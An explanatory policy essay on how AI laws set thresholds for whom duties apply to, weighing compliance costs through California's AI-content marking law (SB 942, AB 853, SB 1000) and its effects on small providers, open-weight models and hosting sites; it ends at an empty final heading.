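# When an AI duty should apply to everyone: matching legal triggers to the cost of compliance

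## What a trigger does and what compliance costs consist of

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the people and companies that build, supply or use AI systems. For example, a company may have to label the images its software makes or publish a plan for preventing disasters. Lawmakers must also decide whom each law binds. Some AI laws bind only big companies, or only the developers of the most powerful models. Others bind everyone who does the regulated activity, sometimes on the grounds that compliance is cheap.

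California has imposed the same duty first with a size threshold and then without one. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 942, which required companies to mark the images, video and audio that their generative AI systems produce. The mark is a latent disclosure, which is machine-readable information in a file that identifies the AI system that produced it. The duty applied only to systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, removed that threshold. The duty now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, according to the bill text published by CalMatters (2026). Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, justified the change by the "low implementation cost" of current marking standards compared with the cost of developing a model, according to *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a staff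 analysis by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. Whether that reasoning holds, and for which other duties, depends on what the threshold was for and what "cost" includes.

### Triggers, thresholds and universal duties

A trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty apply to someone. A threshold is a numerical trigger, below which the duty does not apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives those above a fixed value of some quantity more scrutiny than those below it. A universal duty has no threshold and applies to everyone who does the regulated activity, whatever their size.

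AI laws and bills use five kinds of trigger. The first is the number of users, which comes from platform regulation. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, applies greater scrutiny to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The second is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written as FLOP. The EU's AI Act treats models above 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk by default. The third is revenue or spending. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reserves its fullest duties for developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million.

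The remaining two triggers are qualitative. One is the realism of the output. An early version of SB 1000 would have exempted video games only if they could not produce images that a reasonable person might confuse with reality. Becker dropped the wording after talks with the industry, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). The other trigger is the context of use. Since 2018, many US states have set extra consent or governance requirements for automated systems that make decisions with legal effects on people.

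Finally, a law can do without a trigger of this kind for some or all of its duties. SB 1000 has none for marking, but it keeps a threshold of two million monthly users for the online platforms that must read the marks and show them to the public.

### What legislators use triggers for

Legislators want a trigger to pick out parties whose activity is risky, to pick out parties who can afford to comply, and to leave the enforcer with no more parties than it can supervise. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, an article on using AI to cut the cost of regulation, the most carefully designed proposals try to reach only firms that both behave in the riskiest ways and can best bear the cost.

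But these are often different firms. Bommasani and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built a highly influential model, and note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by conventional measures such as headcount. A headcount threshold could miss developers like these but cover a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise against ordinary company-size thresholds for the most capable models, but accept them where the aim is to protect start-ups.

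SB 53 addresses the mismatch with two thresholds. Training compute above 10^26 operations identifies developers whose models might be dangerous, and revenue then separates the larger companies from the smaller ones. A developer above the compute line but below the revenue line still has to publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents. Only developers above both lines need a full safety framework. Legislators raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The revenue line was therefore a decision about the burden of compliance, and legislators acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

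Enforcement capacity gets less attention in these debates, but the number of parties a regulator would have to oversee varies greatly from one trigger to another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI laws by a Washington think tank, reports three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, from two developers. That count comes from the research group Epoch AI and includes only models whose compute Epoch could estimate, so the true figure is probably higher. Even so, a regulator could list every such developer, while nobody has a comparable list of everyone who has put an image generator online.

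Fuller figures are available outside AI, for the UK's Online Safety Act, which regulates services that host users' content. According to the UK government's *Online Safety act enactment impact assessment*, about 180,000 UK organisations would have been in scope before ministers added exemptions, mostly for low-risk features such as comments under articles. About 25,100 remained, and officials expected only around 20 to meet the thresholds for the heaviest duties. At the consultation stage, officials had estimated that applying detailed duties uniformly to every organisation in scope would cost business £814 million a year, against £206 million for duties scaled to risk. The government rejected the uniform version as disproportionate. Those duties were heavy, and content moderation was by far the largest cost in the later estimates. A duty that costs a firm almost nothing would not create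 such a large difference, which is why the argument from low cost is appealing.

### What makes a threshold workable

Any threshold is a compromise, because most risks rise gradually, but the law treats two nearly identical developers differently if they fall on either side of a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues start from the rule that the quantity measured should match the law's purpose. Headcount or revenue makes sense for sheltering young companies, test results for a dangerous ability are better for preventing its misuse, and the extent of use is better for preventing large-scale disruption.

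Bommasani and colleagues then give three practical tests. *Determination time* is when a developer can know that the law applies. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but learns its user numbers only after release, too late to change how it gathered its training data. *Measurability* is whether people agree on how to take the measurement. *External verifiability* is whether anyone other than the regulated company can check it. New York had a bad experience with this last test. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when regulated parties decide for themselves whether a law covers them, the result can be "widespread null compliance", with hardly anyone concluding that it does.

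No trigger meets every criterion. Compute does well on timing and measurement, and operators of computing facilities can in principle verify it, but it does not reflect how a model is distributed and used. Bommasani and colleagues would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers to examine more closely. User counts are closer to actual impact, but the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may not know how many users it has. Realism seems weakest on measurability, since two reasonable people can disagree about how realistic a picture is.

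A universal duty has the advantage of requiring no counting, but it still leaves some questions about coverage. Someone who adapts a downloaded model has to work out whether that amounts to "producing" a system, and whether a site open to a few hundred hobbyists is publicly accessible.

Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace whatever quantity a trigger uses, as well as adjust the threshold. California took up much of this advice. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early developers can know whether a definition covers them, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it.

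### The parts of compliance cost

Compliance cost is everything a covered party spends or risks because of a duty. Engineering, the work of changing the product, is expensive for some systems, though it is the part people usually have in mind when they call a duty cheap. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might avoid the EU AI Act, cites estimates of up to €400,000 to bring a system into compliance, or as much as 17% on top of development costs. Both are upper-end figures for a demanding law, and we can infer little from them about the cost of adding a mark to an image file.

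Paperwork covers reports, records and correspondence with regulators. Its cost depends heavily on what a company already writes down. Large AI companies already have much of the information that transparency laws require, as Bommasani and colleagues observe. SB 53 lets developers publish this information in the technical documentation they issue with a new model. A two-person firm with no such documents has to write them from scratch.

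Compliance costs also include the coverage check, which is the work of finding out whether a law applies. Even exempt parties have to do it. The UK government expected about 20,000 platforms outside the Online Safety Act to check whether it covered them. It estimated that each check would take just over 20 minutes, because the regulator, Ofcom, offers a guide of about 4,000 words with a quiz. It put the total cost for all platforms making this first check at only £0.3 million. Without such a guide, a firm has to read the statute or pay a lawyer.

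Learning what the law requires takes much longer. For a platform covered by the Act, officials estimated 30 to 55 hours of reading per reader, with one reader even in the smallest firms. They also costed the duty to give users a way to report harmful content. For a very small, low-risk platform that already had a reporting system, they allowed one hour of a programmer's time and one hour for the chief executive to approve the change. Across all platforms over ten years, reading and understanding the rules came to £53.6 million and the reporting duty to £22.0 million. The comparison is a little unfair because the reading covers the whole Act and reporting is one duty among many, but officials had also found their earlier reading estimate far too low once Ofcom's draft guidance appeared. Extra content moderation came to £1.92 billion, about 36 times the cost of the reading. Understanding a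 duty therefore makes up a larger share of the total cost when the duty itself is cheap to carry out.

Legal exposure is the risk of penalties and lawsuits, including for honest mistakes. According to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, California's marking law set a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted each day separately before SB 1000 amended it. A single fault that went unnoticed for 30 days could cost $150,000, many times the price of a modest repair. The amount a firm should set aside depends on how likely enforcement is, which is hard for a small firm to judge.

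The last part of the cost is forgone activity, meaning products that nobody launches, or that their makers withdraw, because of the duty. It never appears in a compliance budget. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper which found that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, led about a third of the apps on the Google Play Store to exit and reduced the benefit to consumers in that market by about a third. A survey of the firms that stayed would have missed this loss.

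### Why a low average can hide a high cost

Some compliance costs grow with the business. A platform with twice as many posts needs more moderators. Other costs are fixed, meaning they are the same for a small firm and a large one. For example, reading a statute takes about as long at a company with ten customers as at one with ten million.

Suppose a duty costs every covered party a fixed $20,000. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.004% of revenue. For one with $100,000, it is 20%, which may be more than its entire profit. The smaller company's cost is 5,000 times larger as a share of revenue.

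One company of the first kind and a hundred of the second, all under the same law, would together earn $510 million and spend $2.02 million on compliance, or about 0.4% of revenue. That is a small share for the industry as a whole, but each of the hundred smaller companies spends a fifth of its revenue. An official who looks only at the average would miss this, because the average mostly reflects the company that earns most of the revenue. Removing a threshold makes the problem worse because it adds the smallest companies, which barely change the average.

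*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports research by Demirer and colleagues which found that, under the GDPR, firms cut their data storage by 26% while their overall production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The paper's review of the evidence concludes that small firms bore the cost and large firms benefited from the resulting market concentration.

Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that American firms spend an average of 1.34% of their wage bill on compliance work. In the journal version of the study, the share peaks at around 500 employees, where it is about 47% greater than in the smallest firms and 18% greater than in the largest. Fixed costs explain why the share falls from medium-sized firms to large ones. The lower share among the smallest firms is probably due in good part to the law itself, which exempts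 them from many duties. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists tiered rules and uneven enforcement among the forces that the researchers believe shape the pattern. Small firms' low spending is therefore weak evidence that they could cheaply bear a duty from which nobody is exempt.

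## California's AI-content marking law: from one million users to everyone

### SB 942 and its threshold

SB 942 originally asked more of companies than the law California passed. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the April 2024 version would have required both a visible label and a hidden mark on AI-generated images and video, and a visible label on text. Covered companies would also have had to register with the state's Department of Technology, which could charge them a fee. The bill already had the million-user threshold, but committee staff gave no reason for that number.

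Four business groups opposed the bill: TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce. They mainly objected that the technology was not ready. They wrote that no program could watermark text, and that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every watermarking method then available and had planted false marks in images. Becker replied that marking would give some protection even if it could not prevent every abuse.

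Legislators then made the visible label optional for users, exempted text from the marking duties and dropped the register. In August the same groups withdrew their opposition in a letter to the senator, TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), though they still expected the standards to need "significant investment and in some cases innovation". The bill at that point covered only services with more than a million users, so the groups were warning about the cost of marking for large companies.

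Newsom signed SB 942, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), on 19 September 2024. The final text gave companies until 1 January 2026 to prepare. It required providers to offer a free tool for checking whether their own system had made a piece of content. Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder* attacked this as a burden on "nascent AI companies", but the 2024 text exempted start-ups until they passed a million users.

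### AB 853 and the parties it added

Hidden marks help the public only if somebody reads them. In October 2025 Newsom approved Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 853 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025), which amended the Act. It postponed the start of AI providers' duties to 2 August 2026 and added duties for three other groups.

| Party | Size threshold | Main duty | Start |
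|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of generative AI systems | More than one million monthly visitors or users until 30 September 2026; none since | Mark output and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 |
| Large online platforms | More than two million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months | Find provenance data in content and show it to users | 1 January 2027 |
| Sites that offer generative AI systems for download | None | Do not knowingly offer a system that fails to mark its output | 1 January 2027 |
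| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | None | Embed provenance data by default | 1 January 2028, for devices first produced from that date |

Platforms have the most to do. They must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users that it exists, and let users inspect it. They must also not knowingly strip it out, as far as that is technically feasible. The statute requires all of the first three tasks, although Senate staff wrote in April 2026 that a platform could choose one. The duty on device makers has no size threshold, even though building a mark into a camera takes real engineering work, but it applies only as far as it is technically feasible and fits adopted standards.

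### The start of the law and the rewrite

Becker introduced SB 1000 on 9 February 2026, and its first version already removed the million-user threshold. The bill carried an urgency clause, which lets a California law take effect on signature, because legislators wanted to correct the Act before it took effect in August. But the Assembly did not pass the bill until 25 August, by 72 votes to none, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. The million-user version was in force for just over eight weeks.

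Because of the urgency clause, small providers came under the Act on the day Newsom signed SB 1000, whereas large companies had almost two years between the signing of SB 942 and the day they had to comply. Anyone following the bill could have prepared, but official publicity was little help. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from Senator Josh Becker's office that gets the start date wrong by a day, presented SB 1000 as a way to improve compatibility with international standards and fix implementation problems. It did not mention that the bill would extend the law to small providers.

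SB 1000 also stops any lawsuit that began before the new text took effect if the conduct at issue is now lawful. For example, a company that failed to offer a visible label in August is no longer liable for it.

The exemptions also changed. The 2024 Act left out services that provide only video games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences not generated by users. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that only video games keep this exemption. The change came late, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was still reporting in June that the bill left the exemption's scope unchanged. The committee's analysis therefore does not match the final law on this point.

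### What a provider must now do

The Act makes no distinction between a company and an individual, or between a paid service and a free one.

A provider must offer a free "disclosure verification tool" that lets anyone check whether the provider's system created or altered an image, video or audio file. Users must be able to upload a file or paste a link, and other software must be able to call the tool without going through the provider's website. The tool must display any provenance data it finds about the system. It may show a person's personal information only if that person has expressly agreed after being warned that copies already in circulation cannot be recalled. The provider must collect feedback on how well the tool works and use it in any attempt to improve the tool.

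The tool has to recognise only the provider's own output, which is far easier than recognising AI-generated content in general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) describes two ways to build such a tool. It can read the mark the provider placed in the file, or compare the file with a stored list of digital fingerprints of everything the system has produced. The second method suits a system that runs entirely on the provider's own servers, but the list grows with every image.

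The Act's definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text, but the tool and the marks it requires concern only images, video and audio. Read literally, the Act requires the maker of a small public chatbot to offer a tool for checking pictures that the chatbot cannot make. A court would probably not insist on this, but the maker still has to read the statute closely, which adds to the cost of checking whether it is covered.

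**The latent disclosure.** Every image, video or audio file that the system creates or alters must carry a hidden mark giving

- the provider's name,
- the system's name and version,
- the time and date,
- a unique identifier, and
- whether the system created the content or altered it.

From 2029 the mark must also indicate whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology, meaning equipment or software that helps people with disabilities. The information can be in the file itself or on a permanent web page that the mark links to. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", work with the checking tool, and comply with or be interoperable with widely recognised industry standards.

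Some of these fields are harder for an individual to fill in than for a company. For a hobbyist, the provider's name may be their own legal name, attached to every picture that strangers make with the system, while for Google it is a brand. A permanent web page is also hard to promise for a project that may close after a year.

**Licensing.** SB 942 required providers to include a marking requirement in their licence contracts and to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled marking. SB 1000 instead requires providers to inform licensees of their obligations. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's right to use the system or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to report that it has fixed the system or stopped using it. If the licensee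 doesn't respond, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must tell the Attorney General. Providers need not monitor their licensees. These rules are hardest to apply to open-weight models.

SB 1000 kept the daily penalty of $5,000 per violation. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, and a plaintiff who wins also recovers legal costs. The penalty is the same for providers of any size, so a hobbyist whose system ran for a year without marking its output could in theory owe $1.825 million. The text is unclear on whether a thousand unmarked images made in one day count as one violation or a thousand. Licensees have a few days after a notice to fix a violation, but the Act gives providers no such period.

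### Two reasons for dropping the threshold

The record contains two reasons for the change. Becker argued that marking costs little compared with developing a model. In April 2026, staff of the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee gave their own reason, that the duty to mark should "also fall on those who download and modify open-source systems".

The staff's reason points to a real gap in SB 942. Somebody could download a popular image model, disable its marking and offer it to 50,000 people a month without being a covered provider. The Act reached that person only through the licence, an arrangement that Assembly staff described in 2024 as "a relatively light touch". A small service can also do serious harm. A single convincing fake recording can deceive a family or a finance department, and the damage depends little on how many people use the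 system that made it.

The staff's reason undermines Becker's, because someone who adapts a downloaded model has usually not paid to develop one. Marking can be cheap compared with building a model from scratch and still be the largest expense for the people the change was meant to reach. Suppose that adding a mark and a checking tool costs $5,000 in working time, a figure chosen only for illustration. That is 0.05% of the development cost for a company that spent $10 million on its model, but 25 times what a hobbyist spent if they adapted someone else's model for $200.

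Senate staff repeated Becker's sentence about cost in their floor analyses in May and August, according to CalMatters' record of the bill. Assembly staff printed nearly all of the same statement but left out that sentence. The record contains no explanation for the omission, but it means that the main Assembly analyses contained no argument about cost for the members who voted on the bill.

### What marking costs

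Neither chamber's policy committee estimated what compliance would cost a provider or how many providers the change would add. The Assembly Appropriations Committee considered only the state's costs, and expected "potential minor costs" for the Department of Justice. That estimate is more plausible if the department brings few cases than if it tries to police every public image generator in California. The closest thing to evidence from providers is still the business groups' 2024 letter, which contains no figures and was about a different version of the law.

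The cost depends heavily on which kind of mark the law requires. The cheaper kind is metadata, descriptive information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Once a file is ready, the provider's software writes the details into a record, signs the record cryptographically so that tampering can be detected, and attaches it to the file. Most of the work is installing the software and arranging a signing certificate. After that, marking each additional file costs almost nothing. Becker's claim is most plausible for this method, because a small provider can use existing tools.

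However, metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot of a picture doesn't preserve it, and some websites remove it when they process an upload. From 2027, AB 853 will prohibit large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data, which will reduce losses from uploads but not from screenshots.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels or sound, so it is more likely to survive when someone copies the content. It also takes more work for the provider. Images, video and audio need different methods, and the provider has to check that the pattern neither spoils the output nor disappears under ordinary editing. The provider also needs a detector that can find the pattern. A small image may not have room for all the required details, which is one reason the Act allows a link instead. Assembly staff wrote in June 2026 that watermarking was still "in its infancy" and that common screenshot,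 compression and editing tools could remove watermarks fairly easily.

The Act does not name either method. A provider that attaches only C2PA metadata follows an industry standard but can hardly call the mark "extraordinarily difficult to remove". It could argue that nothing stronger is technically feasible for its system, and a prosecutor could answer that large companies already use watermarks. Until a court or the Attorney General settles this, a small provider cannot know whether it has to meet the cheaper duty or the more expensive one. Even Becker, who calls current standards inexpensive, warns in the same statement that some marking methods cannot yet withstand deliberate attack or routine file compression.

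### How the bill made the duty lighter

SB 1000 became cheaper to comply with as it moved through the legislature. Most importantly for small providers, they no longer need their own checking tool. They can send users to a third party's tool if it meets the Act's requirements, can read the provider's marks and is easy to find from the provider's interface. If a good shared tool exists, providers would only have to add a link instead of building software.

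Becker added that option only in June. In April, committee staff printed the argument that provenance standards, meaning the mark, cost little. The bill already covered everyone by then, but it still called for each provider to supply its own tool, and the argument left out the cost of that tool.

Other changes reduced the work further. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, so a small provider has one fewer feature to build. Committee staff reported concerns that people could easily fake such labels and that the labels might confuse viewers. Those concerns, rather than cost, led to the change. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, also said that offenders were reportedly labelling real images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated so that investigators would look elsewhere.

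The Act also excludes "minor modifications" such as cropping, resizing, changing colour or brightness, converting file formats and removing background noise. Without that exclusion, an AI tool that only sharpens photographs would have to mark every one.

Finally, the whole duty to mark now applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". SB 942 required the details in the mark only as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable", but SB 1000 dropped "and reasonable". Under the old wording, a provider could have argued that including a detail was possible but unreasonably expensive for a business of its size. The new text provides no obvious basis for that argument, even though it now applies to businesses of every size.

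SB 1000 also added some work. The marking duty used to cover only content that a system created. It now also covers content that a system alters, and the mark has to distinguish between the two. Even so, SB 1000 probably reduced the overall burden on large companies that had already built what the 2024 version required. Small providers took on new duties, though lighter ones than the large companies had faced.

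### Support, requests for changes and speech aids

Nobody registered opposition to SB 1000. The Transparency Coalition, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and ForensicVB supported it. Three other organisations told the Assembly committee in June that they would support the bill if Becker amended it.

TechNet, which had opposed SB 942 for most of 2024, now welcomed the move from visible labels to hidden marks. It asked for an exemption for systems sold to businesses, because a provider doesn't control what its business customers generate. It also wanted more freedom to use data from the checking tool, and direct duties for licensees so that developers would not have to police them. Becker largely granted the request for direct duties on licensees. The final text does not exempt systems sold to businesses, and it limits the use of personal data to what is "strictly necessary" for compliance.

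None of the points the committee quoted from TechNet concerned the threshold. This is unsurprising, since companies with more than a million users were already covered and lost nothing when smaller rivals were covered too. No group on the lists of supporters and opponents mainly represents small developers or hobbyists, so the lack of opposition is weak evidence that they can bear the cost.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy praised the wider coverage but objected unsuccessfully to the removal of the visible label, which it called the most accessible way for consumers to recognise AI content.

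Disability Rights California asked for an exemption for speech aids because of how marking could affect their users, not because of engineering costs. Some people with cerebral palsy or ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, use AI tools to speak their own words in a synthetic voice. A mark on that audio could present their speech as machine-made and reveal that they have a disability.

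The bill introduced in February exempted accessibility products whose output users could not save or download, but Becker removed that exemption in March. After the organisation's letter, Becker worried that a full exemption would let bad actors evade the law, and instead proposed that the hidden mark state whether a system is mainly assistive technology. That would have addressed the complaint about machine-made speech, but it would have disclosed users' disabilities more explicitly.

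The final law postpones the problem by exempting systems designed primarily as assistive technology until 1 January 2029. After that, they must carry marks that identify them as assistive technology. Until then, a provider that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, again counted daily. That is ten times the ordinary rate and a serious risk for a small developer whose product serves both disabled people and others.

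Few speech aids are likely to have a million monthly users, so the old threshold would have automatically kept most of them out of the Act. Once legislators removed it, they had to find such cases one by one. They learned of this one through a letter from an organisation that had the staff to follow legislation.

### Where user thresholds survived

SB 1000 left the threshold for online platforms at two million monthly users. A hobbyist whose AI tool has ten users must mark every picture it makes, while a discussion site with a million users need not read the marks. Legislators may have thought that reading marks costs more than adding them, since a platform has to examine everything people upload and redesign its pages to show the results. But a small platform could also use shared software to read standard marks, and the record of SB 1000 contains no explanation of why low cost should remove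 one threshold and not the other. Exempting small platforms leaves a gap in the system, though a modest one if most people encounter fakes on the largest services.

Washington State also kept a threshold for providers. Governor Bob Ferguson signed HB 1170 on 24 March 2026, three weeks before California senators held their first hearing on SB 1000. *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that Ferguson had asked for the bill in response to AI-generated misinformation. The enacted text, *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), covers producers of generative AI systems that have more than one million monthly users and are open to consumers for personal use.

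Washington legislators had first considered a different trigger. One version described in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* would have covered only companies that had annual revenue above $500 million and had trained a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) using more than a set amount of computing power. That would have missed a very popular image app running on another company's model. A trigger based on the number of users would cover the app, and it fits the aim of limiting misinformation better than one based on how the model was trained.

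Washington also gave businesses more of what they wanted. A Washington State Legislature amendment excluded business-to-business uses, the exemption that TechNet failed to get in California. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report*, a committee removed the requirement for a detection tool and limited the provenance duty to what was "commercially and technically reasonable", which allows arguments about cost. In *AI bills signed into law as Olympia’s focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026), Washington Retail, a trade association that had opposed the bill, says that it became neutral because of negotiations and that the final version focuses on large providers.

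The owner of a small image generator thus has a full marking duty under California's law and none under Washington's. If the website is open to the whole country, the owner has to mark images for California anyway, so Washington's threshold spares the owner only a second set of rules and penalties.

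## What universal marking asks of open-weight models and the sites that host them

Senator Becker's argument that marking is cheap is harder to defend for people who download an open-weight model, change it and publish their version, because they cannot control what others then do with it.

### A hobbyist with a modified image model

Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight image model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a few hundred botanical drawings. Renting a processor for the job costs $200. The hobbyist uploads the new weights (the model's trained parameters) to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them for free.

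SB 1000 very probably covers this person, and staff of the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee wanted it to. Some doubt remains because the Act covers producers of a "system", and a file of weights generates nothing until somebody loads it into other software. Many hobbyists publish just an adapter, a small file of changes that works only with the original model. The Act does not settle whether an adapter counts as a system, so a cautious hobbyist would assume it does.

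Four duties follow.

| Duty | What the hobbyist can do | Limited to what is technically feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every image | Publish the weights with software that adds a mark, though users can remove that step | Yes |
| Offer a free checking tool | Link to somebody else's tool, if a suitable one exists | No |
| Tell licensees about their obligations | Add a paragraph to the licence or download page | No |
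| Act when an identifiable licensee is known to have broken the rules | Send a notice and, if necessary, report the licensee | No |

According to the enacted text published by CalMatters, a link to a suitable outside tool satisfies the whole section on checking tools, including the duties to collect feedback and to let other software call the tool. But users must be able to reach the tool through the system's own interface, and a file of weights has none. A link on the download page is the obvious substitute, though the Act does not specify whether that is enough.

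Marking is harder when a model's weights are open. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can mark each picture before the user receives it. When people download the weights, they make the pictures on their own computers, and the mark usually comes from a separate step in the surrounding software. Anyone who can edit that software can delete the step.

Signed metadata, such as a C2PA record, also requires a secret key. If the hobbyist publishes the key with the model, anybody can sign any picture in the hobbyist's name. Otherwise, each downloader needs their own key. A developer can instead train a model to watermark its pictures without a separate step, but this takes more skill than ordinary fine-tuning, and another user can often remove the watermark with further training.

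The hobbyist can therefore supply a mark that works by default, but cannot ensure that every picture made with the weights carries one.

### The cost of the work and the size of the penalty

If the original developer supplied good marking software, the hobbyist might need only five hours to change the names in the mark, test it, find a checking tool and write the licence notice. At $50 an hour, that work would cost $250. The hobbyist spent only $200 on all development, so Becker's comparison with development costs fails even in this favourable case.

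A different argument could still justify the duty. Asking anyone who publishes an image generator to do $250 of work may be reasonable if marks prevent enough fraud. That argument would need evidence about unmarked pictures from small models, which the legislative record does not contain.

The possible penalty is much larger than the cost of the work. At $5,000 a day, 30 days in violation would cost $150,000, or 600 times the hobbyist's $250. If the hobbyist sees more than a one in 600 chance of paying that sum, the expected penalty exceeds the cost of the work. Penalties for a model that stayed online without a mark from the day Newsom signed SB 1000 until the end of November 2026 would have exceeded $300,000.

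The statute sets the penalty at $5,000 rather than "up to" $5,000, so it gives judges no express power to charge a hobbyist less. A court might still find a very large total penalty unconstitutional, and the public lawyers who enforce the Act have more important targets than a model that makes botanical drawings. However, the California Senate Appropriations Committee noted that widening the definition of a provider might lead to more court cases.

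Deleting the model may not end the producer's legal exposure. Other people may have copied the weights to other sites, and the Act covers anyone who produced a publicly accessible system, even if someone else offers it. The Act also doesn't exempt models published before it took effect, so a hobbyist who uploaded a model in 2023 and lost interest could be violating it today without knowing.

### How far technical feasibility helps

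The marking duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". This gives the hobbyist a real defence, because nobody can guarantee a permanent mark when anyone can edit the software that adds it.

The phrase "to the extent" suggests that providers must do as much as they can, which for the hobbyist means publishing the weights with a marking step switched on. Alternatively, the hobbyist may not have to do anything, because no available mark can meet all the Act's criteria. A prosecutor might argue that a durable mark was feasible all along, since the hobbyist could have kept the weights private and run the model as an online service. The prosecutor's reading would come close to banning open-weight image models in California. It also fits badly with the Act's licensing rules, which assume that providers will hand systems to people who can modify them.

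Those licensing rules also help the hobbyist because they require a provider to act only after learning that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules, and they impose no duty to monitor anyone. It would be odd if the same provider were already liable for every picture an unknown downloader made after deleting the marking step.

The hobbyist is therefore probably fairly safe after publishing a working default mark, but not after publishing only the weights, because adding a marking step is plainly feasible. The clause mostly protects people who know about the law and have tried to comply, so it does little for a hobbyist who has never heard of the Act.

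The clause also covers only the mark. A hobbyist who marks every picture but forgets for 30 days to link to a checking tool faces the same $150,000 as one who marks nothing. If no mark is feasible, the Act still seems to require a tool, even though the tool would have nothing to read.

### The sites that host models

From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will prohibit hosting sites from knowingly making available a generative AI system that does not place the required marks. A hosting site is any website or application from which a California resident can download the source code or weights of a generative AI system. That includes Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and a university's download page. If the hobbyist puts the weights on a personal website, the hobbyist is both provider and host.

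Legislators wrote this duty in 2025, when only providers with more than a million monthly users had to mark their output. Few downloadable models clearly passed that threshold, partly because publishers cannot count the people who run copies at home. A host could reasonably argue that it was free to offer smaller models because they did not have to mark their output. SB 1000 removed that argument, because a model on a public download site is almost by definition publicly accessible. Nearly every image, video or audio generator on such a site must now mark its output, as far as marking is feasible.

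A court would probably apply the hosting rule only to systems that the Act requires to place marks, and on that reading SB 1000 greatly expanded the rule. Read literally, the rule had no size limit even in 2025, since it refers to any system that fails to place the marks. But the literal reading would also forbid hosts to offer text models, which place no marks because the Act does not require them to.

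The final act did not correct this. It changes several sections of the law but not the hosting duty, and it repeats the definition of a hosting site unchanged, including a missing "of" in the phrase about the weights of a system. SB 1000 put the feasibility clause at the front of the marking duty, which may help hosts indirectly. If no mark was feasible for a model, its host can argue that no required marks were missing, but the host would have to know enough about the model to make that argument.

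The rule that treats each day as a separate violation applies to providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but not to hosting sites. A host that knowingly offers one unmarked model for a month might therefore owe $5,000, while the model's publisher owes $150,000. A host with 1,000 such models would owe $5 million if each model counts as one violation. The Act does not specify whether each model, or each download, counts separately.

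A host is liable only if it acts "knowingly", so a host that has never examined a model can say it did not know the marks were missing, while testing every upload would give it the knowledge that makes it liable. The rule therefore discourages the checking that would make it effective, at least until someone complains to the host about a particular model.

Hosts could reduce the risk by asking uploaders to confirm that a model adds marks, removing models after complaints, or blocking downloads from California. Asking for confirmation takes the host little effort, but it leaves the hobbyist to answer a difficult legal question. A large site also loses almost nothing by removing one obscure model, so it has little reason to defend a model whose legal position is unclear. The removal instead harms the hobbyist and the people who wanted to use the model.

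### The dispute over open-source licences

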